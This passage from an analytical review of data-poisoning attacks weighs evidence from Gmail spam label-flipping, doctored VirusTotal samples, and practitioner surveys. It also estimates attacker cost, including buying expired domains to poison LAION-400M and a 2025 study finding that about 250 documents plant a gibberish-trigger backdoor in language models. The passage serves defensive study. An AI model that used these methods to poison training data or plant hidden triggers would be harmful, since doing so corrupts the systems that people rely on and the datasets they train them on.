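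The spammers targeting Gmail flipped labels, much as in the SVM experiments, to get their spam through. The parallel is fairly close because Gmail's defences at the time included a large linear classifier. But Gmail also used a deep-learning classifier and a system that tracks senders' reputations, so mistraining the linear classifier alone would not have been enough to control the outcome.

Bursztein had first-hand knowledge, though he published his account on his own website. He doesn't give the number of false reports, their share of the training data, or the filter's accuracy before and after the attacks. His account is therefore good evidence that spammers try to poison a deployed classifier, but no evidence that they succeeded.

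He advises other companies to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, compare every new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and refuse to release one that fails on a fixed set of trusted examples. An attacker would probably have to overcome similar defenses. The last check relies on trusted data, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also used to choose a penalty.

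### Doctored files in antivirus feeds

Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files, often through VirusTotal, a Google service that scans uploaded files with many products and shares the results. An outsider can upload a file there and wait for it to reach the companies' automated systems.

Microsoft researchers Batchelder and Jia (2013) report in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that an attacker uploaded about 300 altered versions of clean files between 6 March and 12 April 2013. The attacker used Tor, a network that hides the sender's location. The files contained fragments of known virus signatures, the patterns that antivirus products search for. Many companies passed the files on and began to detect them as malicious.

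Microsoft's automated system classified the altered files as disguised malware and generated a signature that also matched clean code. According to *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a 2015 Reuters investigation carried by iTnews, many customers phoned Microsoft because its antivirus program had quarantined legitimate printer software, and Batchelder needed about six hours to find out why.

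A second wave began on 29 April 2013, with about 2,000 junk files that seemed designed to cause accidental signature matches. Batchelder and Jia say the wave almost caused another false alarm. Two of the doctored files reached the collection that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used to compare antivirus products.

Other companies reported similar problems. According to iTnews, a former technology chief at AVG said that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, and Avast found doctored network drivers. iTnews also reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees, who asked not to be named, said the company had planted such files for more than ten years to harm its rivals. Kaspersky denied this and said it had also been a victim in November 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. It remains unclear who carried out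 these well-attested attacks.

Antivirus companies also openly tested how far a false verdict would spread. In 2010, Kaspersky publicised an experiment in which VirusTotal was told that Kaspersky considered ten harmless files malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 companies had declared the files dangerous. The chief executive of Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were harmless. He said that seven products flagged the files at first, and half of all the products did a week later.

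In all these cases, false data entered a shared supply, and customers could lose access to legitimate files. But the failures came from automated signature writing and from companies copying each other's verdicts. None of the accounts measures a statistical classifier before and after retraining.

A later case from VirusTotal is recorded as an attack on machine learning, but there is little evidence that it affected a model. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, credits the security company McAfee with noticing an unusual burst of samples from one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool that rewrites program code to produce many variants of the same file. Some variants would not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the family. An alternative version of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the samples poisoned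 the dataset used by machine-learning models. Neither version reports that a model made more mistakes as a result.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues show how an attacker could use antivirus products to poison a classifier's training data. They insert small malicious patterns into harmless Android apps so that antivirus products label the apps as malware. Researchers and companies often take their training labels from these products, so the false labels pass into the data used to train new classifiers. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's database, which removes one of the main practical objections to label-flipping attacks. This was an experiment, not an observed attack.

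The Gmail and Microsoft accounts are now eight and thirteen years old, so they show little about how often attackers attempt poisoning today.

### What practitioners fear

Surveys might fill this gap, although it is easier to survey people's fear of an attack than its frequency. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, which shows that it worried them but not how often it had happened. Most of the organisations also lacked the tools to detect such attacks or respond to them.

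*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks that concerned them. Asking about encounters is better than asking only about concerns, but practitioners can report only attacks that someone noticed. A company that never compares its new classifier with the old one could mistake poisoning for an ordinary drop in accuracy. It could also blame an attacker for bad data that nobody planted.

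### Can an attacker supply enough data?

The damage in most of the experiments depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean data, so the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends largely on the size of the training set. An attacker could easily send one organisation the 101 messages that disabled SpamBayes, or the 124 emails that make up 3% of the Enron training set. The 75 files in the PDF experiment are fewer than the 300 that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in the first wave of 2013.

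Large services are much harder to poison. Suppose a provider trains on ten million messages and accepts no more than ten from each account. Reaching a poisoning ratio of 3% would then take 300,000 messages from 30,000 accounts. Bursztein describes active black markets for accounts, so an organised group might manage this, but the provider would have a good chance of noticing such a large surge. Similarly, the 2,000 junk files that Microsoft found would be a ratio of only 0.2% for a detector trained on a million clean files.

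*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to tamper with many training examples at once. Some image datasets are distributed as lists of captions and web addresses, and users download the images later. If a listed domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images.

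That is about 40,000 images, far more than in any of the SVM experiments, but only one three-hundredth of the number needed to reach 3%. Reaching 3% would cost more than 300 times as much, because the attacker would run out of cheap domains. She can replace only the images, because the captions are fixed in the list. An attack that requires choosing both the input and the label would have to work around this.

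In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of training data that is poisoned may not matter for some attacks. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

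This doesn't carry over directly to the overall error of an SVM, because a trigger has little or no competition from clean data. Suppose an attacker adds k messages that contain an invented word and carry the label "legitimate". No clean message contains the word, so the poisoned messages alone determine its weight, which can reach kC. With C fixed, that limit is the same for a thousand clean messages as for a million. (If the designer fixes λ instead, C shrinks as the data grow, and the attacker needs more messages.)

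To raise a filter's error on ordinary mail, an attacker has to change the weights of words that ordinary mail uses. Clean messages also determine those weights, and their combined influence grows with their number. If 124 poisoned emails do a certain amount of damage to a filter trained on 4,137 emails, the attacker would need roughly 12,400 to do the same damage to a filter trained on a hundred times as many similar emails.
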